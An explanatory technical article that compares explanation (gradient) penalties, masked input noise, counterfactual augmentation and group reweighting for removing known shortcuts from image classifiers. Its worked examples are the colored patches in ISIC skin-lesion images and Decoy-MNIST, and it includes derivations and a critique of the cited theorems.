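# Explanation penalties compared with masking, counterfactual augmentation and group-robust training for known shortcuts

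## Known shortcuts and four ways to train against them

An image classifier assigns a label to a picture. Developers train it by adjusting its parameters until its outputs match the labels on a large set of pictures. The usual procedure, empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average error on those pictures but does not restrict which parts of a picture the classifier uses. If an incidental object tends to appear with one label in the training pictures, the classifier may rely on that object, score well in development, and then fail on pictures where the object is missing or appears with a different label.

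A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not where people will use the model. The core feature is the evidence that determines the label and that developers want the model to use. Many shortcuts are discovered only after a failure. In the easier case, developers already know the cue and can locate it, which gives them four broad options. They can add a term to the training loss that penalizes the model for relying on the cue, mask the cue, add edited images in which the cue no longer matches the label, or give more weight to existing images in which the two don't match.

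### The colored patches in the ISIC images

Researchers use the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) public archive of skin-lesion images to train classifiers that separate malignant lesions from benign ones. Many of the benign images show a large colored patch next to the lesion. According to *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025), the patches come from a study of moles in children, which placed them beside healthy lesions. The source is probably the archive's "Moles in children" collection of 9,251 benign images. The patch therefore indicates which study took the picture but is unrelated to the lesion's biology.

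Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, counted patches in 8,973 of 19,298 benign ISIC images and in none of 2,506 malignant ones. Here the patch is the shortcut and the look of the lesion is the core feature. A group is all the examples that share one combination of label and shortcut value. Two labels and two shortcut values (patch or no patch) make four groups, but ISIC has images in only three of them because no malignant image has a patch.

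Nauta and colleagues tested how a standard classifier handles such data by retraining the final layers of VGG16, a common image network pretrained on everyday photographs, on ISIC with no correction for the patches. To create the missing fourth group, they cut patches out of benign images and pasted them into malignant test images, keeping the 361 images in which the patch did not cover the lesion.

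| Group | Images in the dataset | Classified correctly in the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, patch | 8,973 | 99.9% |
| Benign, no patch | 10,325 | 53.7% |
| Malignant, no patch | 2,506 | 88.6% |
| Malignant, patch | 0 | 19.1% (patches pasted in) |

Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. For this classifier it is 53.7% across the groups in ISIC and 19.1% when the constructed group is included. The second figure is the one that matters in a clinic, because pasting in a patch flipped 69.5% of the classifier's predictions on malignant lesions. A test set drawn from the same archive could not have produced that figure.

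The patch doesn't account for all of the gap between the two benign groups. When Nauta and colleagues covered the patches in benign test images with synthetic skin, the classifier still got 78.8% of them right, compared with 53.7% of benign images that never had a patch. The patched lesions seem to be easier cases, so comparing the groups mixes reliance on the shortcut with the difficulty of the lesions. Changing only the patch within an image measures that reliance more cleanly. Measured this way, recent models still show the problem. Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *S²COPE*, trained a simple classifier on features from a modern vision-language model and found a patch-induced error rate of 74.9% on malignant images. Removing the training images that their method flagged as containing patches reduced the rate only to 59.9%.

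A counterexample is a training example in which the shortcut points to the wrong label. In ISIC, the 10,325 benign images without a patch are counterexamples to the rule "no patch means malignant", but no image is a counterexample to the dangerous rule, "patch means benign". Perfect confounding is the extreme case, in which the training data contain no counterexamples at all.

### What each method needs

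Explanation penalties and masking both start from a mask, a per-example map that marks the input region the model should ignore. The masks for ISIC were easy to make. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) used a standard algorithm to divide each image into segments of similar color, then kept the segments whose average color was far from a typical Caucasian skin tone. The masks were good but not exact. Nauta and colleagues reused them, found that some left part of the patch uncovered, and widened them all slightly. Cues with irregular shapes took more work. For the ink marks that surgeons draw on skin, annotators for *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* (2026) looked through the whole image collection and outlined each mark by hand with a brush tool.

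Given a mask, a developer can change the pixels inside it. Region replacement overwrites the region with a fill value or with content from another example. Region noise adds small random values only inside the region during training. The developer can instead leave the pixels unchanged and use the mask in the loss. This requires an attribution map, which scores how much each input feature influenced the model's output. The simplest is the input gradient, the derivative of a model output with respect to each input feature. An explanation penalty is a loss term that penalizes attribution on the marked region, and a gradient penalty is an explanation penalty that uses squared input gradients.

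Counterfactual augmentation adds examples edited to change either the shortcut or the core feature while keeping the other. The edits have to be convincing. For ISIC images, *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) describes replacing patches by hand with clean skin from elsewhere, while Nauta and colleagues pasted patches in. An editor may well use masks to cut out the patches, but a few dozen good patches can supply thousands of new images, so not every training image needs a mask.

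Reweighting requires the least annotation, a group label for each image (here, patch or no patch) and no mask. The developer then gives rare groups more weight or, as in Group DRO, concentrates training on whichever group currently has the highest loss. But reweighting also requires counterexamples to the shortcut, and ISIC has no malignant images with a patch to upweight. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, give this as a reason to prefer masks in fields such as medical imaging, where data with enough examples of every group may not exist.

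### The gradient penalty of 2017

The explanation penalty that most later work starts from is that of Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. For $N$ training examples, $D$ input features and $K$ classes, their loss is

$$L=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}-y_{nk}\log\hat y_{nk}\;+\;\lambda_1\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\hat y_{nk}\Big)^2\;+\;\lambda_2\sum_i\theta_i^2 .$$

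The first term is cross-entropy, the ordinary classification loss, which shrinks as the model puts more probability on the right label. Here $y_{nk}$ is 1 if example $n$ belongs to class $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat y_{nk}$ is the model's predicted probability for that class. The last term keeps the model's parameters $\theta_i$ small, a routine precaution against overfitting.

The middle term is new and penalizes sensitivity to features marked as irrelevant. The mask $A_{nd}$ is 1 where feature $d$ of example $n$ should not matter and 0 elsewhere. The derivative measures how much the summed log-probabilities would change if that feature changed slightly. Squaring makes increases and decreases count equally, and $\lambda_1$ sets the strength of the penalty. The term does not penalize sensitivity where the mask is 0, so an example whose mask is all zeros adds nothing to it, and annotators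 can leave some examples unmarked.

Ross and colleagues chose log-probabilities over plain probabilities because they worked best in practice. The two-class case suggests why. Let $z$ be the model's raw score and $p$ the probability it gives to the first class. The derivative of $p$ with respect to an input feature is $p(1-p)$ times the derivative of $z$, so at $p=0.999$ it is about a thousandth of the derivative of the score. A model that had become very confident because of a shortcut would therefore incur almost no penalty. For the summed log-probabilities, the factor is $1-2p$, which is close to $-1$ at $p=0.999$. The drawback is that this factor is zero at $p=0.5$, so the penalty vanishes there however strongly the score depends on the shortcut.

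The paper also gives two reasons for leaving the misleading features in place and penalizing the model for using them, rather than altering the data. First, simulating perturbations requires someone to work out a suitable change for each domain. Second, deleting the marked region treats the mask as exact, and human masks may be imprecise. The first reason is valid, though a perturbation is not hard to devise for a gray square or a colored patch. The second holds for masks that are too large, since a soft penalty leaves the model some room to use good evidence that the annotator marked by mistake. It does not hold for masks that are too small, because the penalty, like deletion, does not cover the shortcut pixels outside the mask.

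Tuning $\lambda_1$ for accuracy on held-out validation data, the usual method, can favor a model that uses the shortcut, because the validation data may contain it too. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the penalty and the cross-entropy have roughly equal magnitudes. In their tests, being off by a factor of ten did little harm, but with a far larger value the penalty overwhelmed the cross-entropy and the model guessed at random.

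Their best-known test uses Decoy-MNIST, a modified version of the MNIST handwritten digits. Each image has a 4×4 gray swatch in a randomly chosen corner. In the training set, the shade is $255-25y$, where $y$ is the digit, so a zero has a white swatch, a nine has a nearly black one, and the swatch alone always identifies the digit. In the test set, the shades are random. A small network with two hidden layers reached 98% training accuracy and 96% test accuracy on plain MNIST. On Decoy-MNIST, the same network reached 99.6% training accuracy but only 55% test accuracy. With masks on the swatches and $\lambda_1=1000$, its test accuracy returned to the level of plain MNIST.

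Rieger and colleagues later repeated the test with a convolutional network and got similar results. Over thirty runs, accuracy was 60.1% without a penalty and 99.0% with the 2017 gradient penalty, although the same penalty lowered performance on ISIC. The effect on Decoy-MNIST looks solid, but the dataset is about as favorable a case as one could design, because the swatch never overlaps the digit and the masks are exact. The original experiment also compares the penalized network only with an unpenalized one and the plain-MNIST baseline. It did not test randomizing the swatch shades in the training images, which would have made the training data match the test data by construction. The experiment therefore shows that the penalty can remove a shortcut, but not whether the developer needed a penalty to do it.

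### A shortcut in two features

The comparison is exact in a model small enough to solve by hand. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$. The core feature is $c=y+\varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and variance 0.25 and is independent of the label. The shortcut $s$ equals $y$ in every training example (perfect confounding). The model $f=ac+bs$ has two learned weights, $a$ and $b$. The sign of $f$ is the predicted label, and the loss is the squared error $(y-f)^2$. Heo and colleagues analyze a regression problem of the same form, but with any number of shortcut features.

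Putting $c=y+\varepsilon$ and $s=y$ into the error gives

$$y-f=(1-a-b)\,y-a\,\varepsilon .$$

Now square this and average over the training data. The cross term drops out because the noise averages to zero for either label, and $y^2$ is always 1, so the expected loss is

$$(1-a-b)^2+0.25\,a^2 .$$

Neither part can be negative, and both are zero only at $a=0$, $b=1$. The ERM solution therefore gives the core feature no weight and outputs the shortcut, with zero training loss. If the shortcut is reversed at deployment, so that $s=-y$, the model outputs $-y$ and is wrong on every example.

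The core feature alone would have predicted the label well. With $b$ fixed at zero, the best weight is $a=0.8$ and the loss is 0.2. If the noise is Gaussian, the sign of that model's output is correct about 97.7% of the time, regardless of $s$. ERM does not select this solution because a loss of zero is achievable, and the difference in loss is due entirely to the noise in $c$. Without that noise, every pair of weights with $a+b=1$ would fit the training data equally well.

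The input gradient of this model is the same at every example: $a$ for the core feature and $b$ for the shortcut. A mask on $s$ selects $b$, so penalizing the squared gradient of the output adds $\lambda b^2$ to the loss. The developer could instead change the data by setting $s$ to zero, adding noise to it, or adding examples in which it has the wrong sign. Each of these methods either raises the loss when $b$ is large or removes the benefit of a large $b$, and noise of a suitable size has the same effect on the weights as the penalty.

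In a deep network, a gradient penalty requires computing a second derivative at each training step, which Rieger and colleagues report more than doubles the memory needed for training. Editing the data avoids this, but the developer must decide what to put in the shortcut region. If that region is known, does changing the data have the same effect as penalizing the explanation?

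## Why noise in a region acts like a gradient penalty

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that adding a little random noise to a model's inputs during training changes the average loss in almost the same way as adding a penalty on the squared input gradient. (Tikhonov regularization is the general name for penalties on a function's derivatives.) Bishop was studying overfitting, so he added noise to the whole input. If the noise is small and confined to a mask, it has nearly the same effect as penalizing the input gradient inside that mask.

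### Averaging the loss over the noise

Take a model with a single output $f(x)$, a training example with target $y$, and squared error as the loss. Write $r=f(x)-y$ for the error on the clean input, $f_i$ for the derivative of $f$ with respect to input feature $i$, and $f_{ij}$ for the second derivatives. Each time the example comes up in training, the developer adds a fresh random vector $\xi$ to $x$. Its components have mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ and are uncorrelated with each other. If the noise is small, a Taylor expansion gives

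$$f(x+\xi)\approx f(x)+\sum_i \xi_i f_i+\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}\xi_i\xi_j f_{ij}.$$

Subtracting $y$, squaring, and keeping everything up to second order in the noise gives

$$\big(f(x+\xi)-y\big)^2\approx r^2+2r\sum_i\xi_i f_i+\Big(\sum_i\xi_i f_i\Big)^2+r\sum_{i,j}\xi_i\xi_j f_{ij}.$$

The $\tfrac12$ has gone from the last term because squaring produces the product of $r$ and the second-order part twice. Now average over the noise. The term that is linear in $\xi$ averages to zero. In the remaining terms, $\xi_i\xi_j$ averages to $\sigma^2$ when $i=j$ and to zero otherwise, so

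$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\big(f(x+\xi)-y\big)^2\approx r^2+\sigma^2\sum_i f_i^2+\sigma^2\, r\sum_i f_{ii}.$$

The noise adds two terms to the ordinary loss. The first is the squared input gradient multiplied by the noise variance. The second is a curvature term, the error times the sum of the second derivatives.

The squared-gradient and curvature terms have the same weight here. Bishop's printed equation has an extra factor of $\tfrac12$ on the curvature term, which looks like a slip. A simple case confirms the equal weights. Let $f(x)=x^2$ with target 0, so the noisy loss is $(x+\xi)^4$. Under Gaussian noise, its average is exactly $x^4+6\sigma^2x^2+3\sigma^4$. The squared gradient contributes $4\sigma^2x^2$, and the curvature term at full weight contributes $2\sigma^2x^2$. At half weight, the coefficient of $\sigma^2x^2$ would be 5 instead of 6. Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011) also found equal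 weights when they redid the expansion in *Adding noise to the input of a model trained with a regularized objective*, and Bishop's own formula for cross-entropy has the full coefficient. The extra factor does not affect his main conclusion, because he then drops the curvature term.

### Why the curvature term drops out

Bishop wanted to remove the curvature term because it has no lower bound, which makes it unsafe to minimize directly, and because its derivatives take a lot of computation.

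His argument averages the curvature term over examples that have the same input but can have different targets. If $m(x)$ is the mean target at $x$, this replaces $r$ with $f(x)-m(x)$. With enough data, a sufficiently flexible model trained on squared error learns $f(x)=m(x)$, and small noise shifts the solution from this by an amount proportional to $\sigma^2$. The average error at each $x$ is then of order $\sigma^2$, so the curvature term is of order $\sigma^4$, which is negligible beside the squared-gradient term. Individual errors can stay large as long as they cancel at each $x$. The argument does not apply early in training, or to a model too rigid to fit $m$.

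This argument has a gap. The curvature term is close to zero near the optimum, but its derivative with respect to the model's function is not, and that derivative shifts the minimum. Suppose $y=x^2$ exactly, $x$ has a standard normal distribution, the model can represent any function, and $\sigma^2=0.01$. Training with noise then gives about $0.980x^2+0.010$, while the gradient penalty gives about $0.980x^2+0.020$. Both flatten the curve by about 2%, but their offsets differ by about 0.01, which is as large as the noise variance. Bishop's claim that the two minimizers agree to first order in the noise variance is therefore too strong. The discrepancy is half the noise variance times the second derivative of the mean target $m$, so it disappears when $m$ is linear in the noisy feature.

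In *Staying on the Manifold*, Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025) drop the same term by assuming that the model fits every training target exactly. They also cite recent work in which the neglected part of the second derivative greatly affected the shape of the loss surface. I don't expect the offset in the example above to matter much for shortcuts, since the flattening is what reduces reliance on a cue.

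### Noise inside a mask

To confine the noise to a marked region, multiply each component by the mask value $A_i$. Features outside the region then have no noise, and the averaged loss becomes

$$r^2+\sigma^2\sum_i A_i f_i^2+\sigma^2\, r\sum_i A_i f_{ii}.$$

Without the curvature term, this is a masked gradient penalty of strength $\sigma^2$. It has the same form as the 2017 loss, but uses the gradient of the model's output instead of the gradient of the summed log-probabilities. If the mask covers the whole input, it becomes a general smoothness penalty, which Ross and colleagues trace to work by Drucker and Le Cun in 1992.

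The noise variance $\sigma^2$ equals the penalty strength only if the noisy loss replaces the clean one. Heo and colleagues, who call region noise Avg-Ex, keep the clean loss and add the noisy loss with weight $\alpha$. The penalty on the squared gradient then has strength $\alpha\sigma^2/(1+\alpha)$ relative to the total error term, or half the noise variance when $\alpha=1$.

A linear model has no curvature or higher-order terms, so the match is exact for noise of any size. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) describes it as well known that linear regression with noisy features is equivalent to ridge regression, which penalizes squared weights.

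The two-feature model from the previous section is linear, so it can be solved completely. Its output is $f=ac+bs$, with core feature $c=y+\varepsilon$ and shortcut $s=y$. Adding noise $\xi$ of variance $\lambda$ to the shortcut changes the error to

$$y-f=(1-a-b)\,y-a\,\varepsilon-b\,\xi ,$$

and the expected loss to

$$(1-a-b)^2+0.25\,a^2+\lambda b^2 .$$

The last term is exactly the gradient penalty $\lambda b^2$. At the minimum, both derivatives are zero, which gives $1-a-b=0.25a$ and $1-a-b=\lambda b$. Together these give

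$$a=\frac{1}{1.25+0.25/\lambda},\qquad b=\frac{0.25\,a}{\lambda}.$$

The ratio of the weights is $a/b=\lambda/0.25$, the noise variance of the shortcut divided by that of the core feature. The shortcut measured the label perfectly until the noise was added, and the model now weights each feature according to its precision. The last column below assumes that $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian and that in deployment the shortcut is noise-free but reversed, so that $s=-y$.

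| Noise variance or penalty strength λ | Core weight a | Shortcut weight b | Correct with the shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.267 | 0.667 | 0.1% |
| 0.25 | 0.444 | 0.444 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 93.3% |
| 100 | 0.798 | 0.002 | 97.7% |

A small amount of noise helps very little here. At $\lambda=0.1$, a third of the weight has moved off the shortcut, but the model still gets almost every reversed example wrong. It does better than chance on them only once the shortcut is noisier than the core feature. At $\lambda=1$, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, as large as the shortcut signal. In the linear model, noise is exactly equivalent to a gradient penalty even at this size. In a deep network, Bishop's theorem establishes the equivalence only for small noise, which may be too little to help.

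Bishop also describes a way to avoid retraining, which is to train without noise and then compute a one-step correction to the weights from the second derivatives of the loss. For the two-feature model, the correction changes $(a,b)$ from $(0,1)$ to $(4\lambda,\;1-5\lambda)$. At $\lambda=0.01$ this gives 0.040 and 0.950, close to the exact 0.038 and 0.952. At $\lambda=1$ it gives 4 and $-4$, which is useless, because the correction can only adjust a model slightly, not move it from one feature to another.

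### Cross-entropy puts the pressure on different examples

Most classifiers train on cross-entropy, and there region noise and the 2017 penalty are no longer the same. Take two classes, with labels $y$ of 0 or 1. Let $z$ be the logit (the model's raw score), $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$ the predicted probability of class 1, and $g_i$ the derivative of the logit with respect to feature $i$. The cross-entropy is $\log(1+e^z)-yz$. Its first derivative with respect to $z$ is $p-y$ and its second is $p(1-p)$. The same expansion as before gives an average increase in the loss of

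$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i A_i\Big[p(1-p)\,g_i^2+(p-y)\,z_{ii}\Big],$$

where $z_{ii}$ is the second derivative of the logit. The curvature term averages out when the predicted probabilities match the true frequencies, for the same reason as in the squared-error case. What remains is the squared logit gradient with weight $p(1-p)$. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* has the same weight for logistic regression. Bishop's formula looks different because it uses the gradient of the probability, but substituting $p(1-p)g_i$ for that gradient gives the same expression.

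The 2017 penalty uses the gradient of the summed log-probabilities, $(1-2p)g_i$, so its weight on the squared logit gradient is $(1-2p)^2$.

| Predicted probability p | Weight under small noise, p(1−p) | Weight under the 2017 penalty, (1−2p)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.724 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.96 |
| 0.999 | 0.0010 | 0.996 |

Small noise therefore mainly affects examples the model is unsure about, while the 2017 penalty mainly affects examples it is confident about. Training usually starts with probabilities near 0.5, so noise discourages reliance on the shortcut from the beginning, and its effect fades as the model becomes more confident. The penalty starts near zero and grows as confidence increases.

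This matters for ISIC, where only benign images have patches and therefore nonempty masks. A model that relies on the patch gets nearly all of those images right, probably with high confidence, and small noise has the least effect on confident predictions. If the logit is $z=ks$, the shortcut is $s=1$ and the label is 1, the quantity that noise penalizes, $p(1-p)k^2$, peaks at about 0.44 when $k$ is 2.4, then falls to 0.0045 when $k$ is 10. Past the peak, relying more on the shortcut makes the penalty smaller. Under the 2017 penalty, the corresponding quantity at $k=10$ is almost 100.

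One weight falls as the other rises, since $(1-2p)^2=1-4p(1-p)$. Combining a 2017 penalty of strength $\lambda_1$ with noise of variance $8\lambda_1$ would therefore penalize the squared logit gradient equally at every confidence level, to second order. This algebra is a reason to try them together, but it isn't experimental evidence, and it holds only while the noise changes the logit by much less than 1.

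With more than two classes, the 2017 penalty can also miss a masked pixel's effect on the predicted probabilities. Let $g_k$ be the derivative of class $k$'s logit with respect to one masked pixel. Noise penalizes the variance of the $g_k$ under the predicted probabilities. The 2017 penalty squares the difference between their plain average and their probability-weighted average, then multiplies by the square of the number of classes. Suppose three classes have probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and increasing the pixel by 1 doesn't change the first logit, raises the second by 1 and lowers the third by 1. Both averages are zero, so the 2017 penalty is zero, but the variance is 0.2.

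### Correlated noise

The noise in different pixels need not be independent. If its covariance matrix is $C$, the squared-gradient term for squared error becomes

$$\nabla f^{\top} C\,\nabla f=\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\,f_i f_j .$$

Independent noise on the masked pixels is the case where $C$ has $\sigma^2$ on the diagonal for those pixels and zeros everywhere else. Other choices of $C$ specify other changes that the model should ignore.

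In Decoy-MNIST, the shade of a 16-pixel swatch identifies the digit, but independent noise in the 16 pixels mostly cancels out and barely changes the average shade. Suppose the output has the same derivative $g$ for every swatch pixel. Independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ then gives a penalty of $16\sigma^2g^2$. Adding one shared random offset to all 16 pixels, with the same variance per pixel, gives $(16g)^2\sigma^2=256\sigma^2g^2$, which is 16 times as much. However, a shared offset does not penalize a model that uses contrast within the swatch, because the derivatives then cancel in the sum. The same formula applies to random shifts along a color or texture direction.

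Jacobsen and colleagues choose the covariance from the shape of the data. They assume the inputs lie on a curved surface in a higher-dimensional space, where ordinary noise would mostly push points off the surface. Their simplest method projects Gaussian noise onto the plane tangent to the surface at each point, so it penalizes only the part of the gradient along that plane. Two other methods move the point along the surface, one by a shortest path (geodesic noise) and the other by a random walk (Brownian noise).

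They tested the methods on regression problems over six surfaces in three dimensions, with a small network and at most 200 training points. On the Swiss roll, a strongly curved, rolled-up sheet, ordinary noise gave the same error as training without noise. Tangent noise reduced the error to 0.62 times that level, geodesic noise to 0.47 and Brownian noise to 0.46. On the other five surfaces, the differences were within the reported uncertainty. None of the tasks had a shortcut.

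When the data contain a shortcut, noise that follows the data can be the wrong choice. In the two-feature model, every training point lies on one of two lines, $s=1$ or $s=-1$, and only the core feature varies along each line. Noise that stays on those lines never changes the shortcut feature. It adds $\lambda a^2$ to the loss, which penalizes use of the core feature and leaves the ERM solution $a=0$, $b=1$ unchanged. The developer still needs a mask, or some other knowledge of the shortcut, to decide where to add noise.

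### What each method costs

Training on noisy inputs needs one forward and one backward pass, the same as ERM. A gradient penalty must also differentiate through the input gradient. On ISIC, Heo and colleagues found that training with the gradient penalty took 2.3 times as long as ERM. Their version of region noise adds one or more noisy passes to the clean one, so even a single noisy copy would roughly double ERM's computation and remove most of the saving over the gradient penalty.

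Noise also gives only a random estimate of the penalty. A single draw still includes the linear term $2r\sum_i\xi_i f_i$, which for small noise is usually much larger than the squared gradient term. If the error $r$ is 0.5 and the noise typically changes the output by 0.1, the linear term has a standard deviation of 0.1, while the squared-gradient term averages 0.01. Averaging about 100 draws reduces the random variation to the size of the penalty. Training reduces it too, by averaging over many examples and steps. A developer can cancel the linear term exactly by using each noise vector together with its negative, but this requires a second pass. Rifai and colleagues note that the approximation assumes an infinite number of noisy inputs, whereas training uses a finite number.

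Their experiments give some idea of how close the two methods are in practice. They trained small networks on handwritten digits that contained no shortcut, applying noise or a gradient penalty to the whole image. On MNIST, the test error was 1.82% with neither, 1.33% with noise and 1.31% with the gradient penalty, so the two methods differed by two images in 10,000. On USPS, a smaller set of digits, both methods reduced the error from 5.74% to 4.85%. The noise that worked best had a standard deviation of 0.1 on pixel values between 0 and 1, which is small enough that Bishop's theorem should apply.

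Combining the two reduced the error further, to 1.19% on MNIST and 4.6% on USPS. The gains are small, at 12 images on MNIST and about 5 on USPS, and the paper reports no error bars. The proposed combination leaves the classification loss on clean inputs and evaluates the gradient penalty at noisy ones. Expanding that penalty, with strength $\lambda$, gives

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\xi\|\nabla f(x+\xi)\|^2\approx\lambda\|\nabla f(x)\|^2+\lambda\sigma^2\|H\|^2+\lambda\sigma^2\,\nabla f\cdot\nabla\Big(\sum_i f_{ii}\Big),$$

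where $\|H\|^2$ is the sum of all squared second derivatives. (The paper prints $2\lambda\sigma^2$ for the coefficient of $\|H\|^2$. The case $f=x^2$ gives $\lambda\sigma^2$, since $4(x+\xi)^2$ averages to $4x^2+4\sigma^2$.) The developer can therefore set the pressure on the gradient with $\lambda$ and the pressure on curvature with $\sigma^2$. Noise in the ordinary loss affects the squared second derivatives only at order $\sigma^4$.

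Rifai and colleagues wanted the curvature penalty because a small gradient at a training point guarantees only that the function is flat for an infinitesimal step away from it. A function can be level at the tip of a spike and fall steeply on either side. Evaluating the penalty at nearby points penalizes such spikes, but only as far as the noise reaches, which here is about a tenth of the pixel range. Removing a colored patch from a skin image changes the patch's pixels by far more than that.

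## Where the link between noise and gradient penalties fails

A model can have zero slope at every training point and still change a great deal between them. Suppose a model's output depends on a single shortcut value $s$ through

$$f(s)=3s^2-2s^3,$$

and $s$ is either 0 or 1 in every training example. The slope is $6s(1-s)$, which is zero at both values, so the gradient penalty is zero. Yet the output goes from 0 to 1 when $s$ does, so the model relies on the shortcut completely.

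Noise does slightly better. At $s=0$, noise of standard deviation 0.1 shifts the mean output by 0.03 and, if the target is 0, adds about 0.0028 to the average squared error. This increase comes from higher-order terms, because the second-order expansion in the previous section gives zero when both the slope and the error are zero. Replacing $s=0$ with $s=1$ shifts the output by 1 and adds 1 to the squared error, about 360 times as much as the noise adds.

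A network needs only two ReLU units to build a function like this. (A ReLU outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise.) The function

$$f(s)=2\max(s-0.25,\,0)-2\max(s-0.75,\,0)$$

is 0 up to $s=0.25$ and 1 from $s=0.75$ onward. At $s=0$, noise of standard deviation 0.1 reaches the sloping part in only 0.6% of draws and shifts the mean output by 0.0004. At a standard deviation of 0.5, about 31% of draws reach it.

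### What zero slopes at the training points guarantee

Heo and colleagues analyze the problem using a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Their model has two input features, and the second is the shortcut. Each feature has a length scale, and the function varies more slowly along a feature with a longer length scale. They give both features the same prior distribution for the inverse squared length scale, with mean $\tau$. They then fit the function to the labels and require its slope along the shortcut to be zero at every training point, which is the best a gradient penalty could achieve.

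Their Theorem 1 gives a lower bound on how much the fitted function changes when the shortcut changes by $\delta$. The bound is proportional to $\delta\tau$, so for a given $\delta$ it is small only when $\tau$ is small, meaning the function is very smooth. Zero slopes at the training points therefore constrain the function elsewhere only if it is very smooth. Heo and colleagues point out that a deep network has no setting for smoothness along the shortcut alone. In practice the developer has to smooth the whole model, for example with strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights), which also makes the core feature harder to learn.

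The theorem can't hold as written for every dataset. Reversing the sign of every label reverses the sign of the fitted function, so a positive change in output becomes negative, and no positive lower bound can hold for both. The proof also averages over length scales but treats some coefficients that depend on them as fixed.

Its conclusion does hold in a two-point example that can be solved exactly. The label is $+1$ at $(c,s)=(1,1)$ and $-1$ at $(-1,-1)$, where $c$ is the core feature and $s$ is the shortcut. The model must have zero slope along $s$ at both points, and it uses the same length scale for both features. Moving from $(1,1)$ to $(1,-1)$ reverses the shortcut but leaves the core feature unchanged, so the output should still be 1.

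| Length scale | Output with the shortcut reversed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.98 |

Without the slope conditions, the output at this point is 0 at every length scale, because the point is equally far from both training points. The slope conditions have little effect until the length scale is about 2, the distance between the two shortcut values.

Heo and colleagues give a similar result for two-layer ReLU networks. If all the masked gradients are zero at the training points, their upper limit on the change in output grows with the size of the perturbation and with the squared size of the network's weights. The output can still change because, as in the two-unit example, a unit that is off at a training point contributes no gradient there but can switch on when the shortcut changes. Since the result is only an upper limit, it shows that small weights help,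 but not that they are necessary.

Theorem 2 covers robust training, which also fits the labels at perturbed inputs. Let $C$ be the largest distance, measured along the shortcut, from any possible input to the nearest input where the trained model's loss is low. Heo and colleagues call $C$ "coverage", although it measures the gap in coverage. Their bound is

$$|f(x_1,x_2+\delta)-f(x_1,x_2)|\le 2C\,\tau\,\delta_{\max}f_{\max},$$

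where $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest distance along the shortcut from any input to its nearest training point, and $f_{\max}$ is the largest output. A developer can now reduce the bound by shrinking $C$, with no need for a smaller $\tau$. This proof has a gap too, since it takes the largest distance out of a sum whose terms can have opposite signs. The theorem also assumes a small $C$ and does not show that any training method achieves one. In the two-unit example, perturbations of at most 0.1 around $s=0$ and $s=1$ never reach the slope.

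An experiment on a single toy dataset shows the predicted failure in an ordinary three-layer network. The data were points in a plane where only the horizontal coordinate should matter. With a gradient penalty and no weight decay, the boundary between the classes was almost vertical at the training points but curved elsewhere. Strong weight decay straightened it. The robust method IBP-Ex gave nearly vertical boundaries without any weight decay.

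### Average, worst-case and guaranteed perturbations

The robust methods all start from the same objective. For an input $x$ with label $y$ and mask $A$, it is

$$\ell\big(f(x),y\big)+\alpha\max_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty\le\kappa}\ell\big(f(x+A\odot\epsilon),y\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second, weighted by $\alpha$, is the highest loss reachable by changing each masked pixel by at most $\kappa$. Finding that maximum exactly is impractical in a deep network, so Heo and colleagues test three approximations.

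Avg-Ex, the region noise of the previous section, replaces the maximum loss with the average loss over random draws of Gaussian noise. The experiments used standard deviations from 0.03 to 2, and the larger values are well outside the range where noise approximates a gradient penalty. Avg-Ex's weakness is that random draws rarely come near the worst case.

PGD-Ex uses projected gradient descent to search for the worst-case perturbation of the masked pixels. Each step changes the pixels in the direction that raises the loss, then pulls back any pixel that has moved by more than $\kappa$. Heo and colleagues used seven steps. On ISIC, training took 4.9 times as long as with ERM. The search can stop at a local maximum, so a low loss at the perturbation it finds doesn't guarantee a low loss everywhere in the allowed range.

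IBP-Ex gives that guarantee through interval bound propagation. It assigns each masked pixel the interval from $\kappa$ below its value to $\kappa$ above it, then calculates the range of values each unit could take, layer by layer. The last layer gives a lower and an upper limit for every class score. The method trains on the worst case, which combines the lower limit for the correct class with the upper limits for the others. Training took only 2.2 times as long as ERM, but the ranges can be far too wide. If two units both equal $s$, which can lie anywhere between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$, and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0. Interval arithmetic treats the units as independent and returns a range from $-2\kappa$ to $2\kappa$. Such errors build up with depth, and Heo and colleagues recommend the method only for networks with fewer than four layers.

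They also tested the models on benign ISIC images whose patches had been filled with a mean value to resemble skin. Accuracy on those images fell from 99.0% to 62.2% after PGD-Ex training and from 98.5% to 81.6% after IBP-Ex training. They attribute the difference to PGD's local search, but with three runs and standard deviations of about 17 points, it is uncertain which method does better. Both models lost a lot of accuracy, so robustness to pixel changes of limited size had not made them robust to losing the patch.

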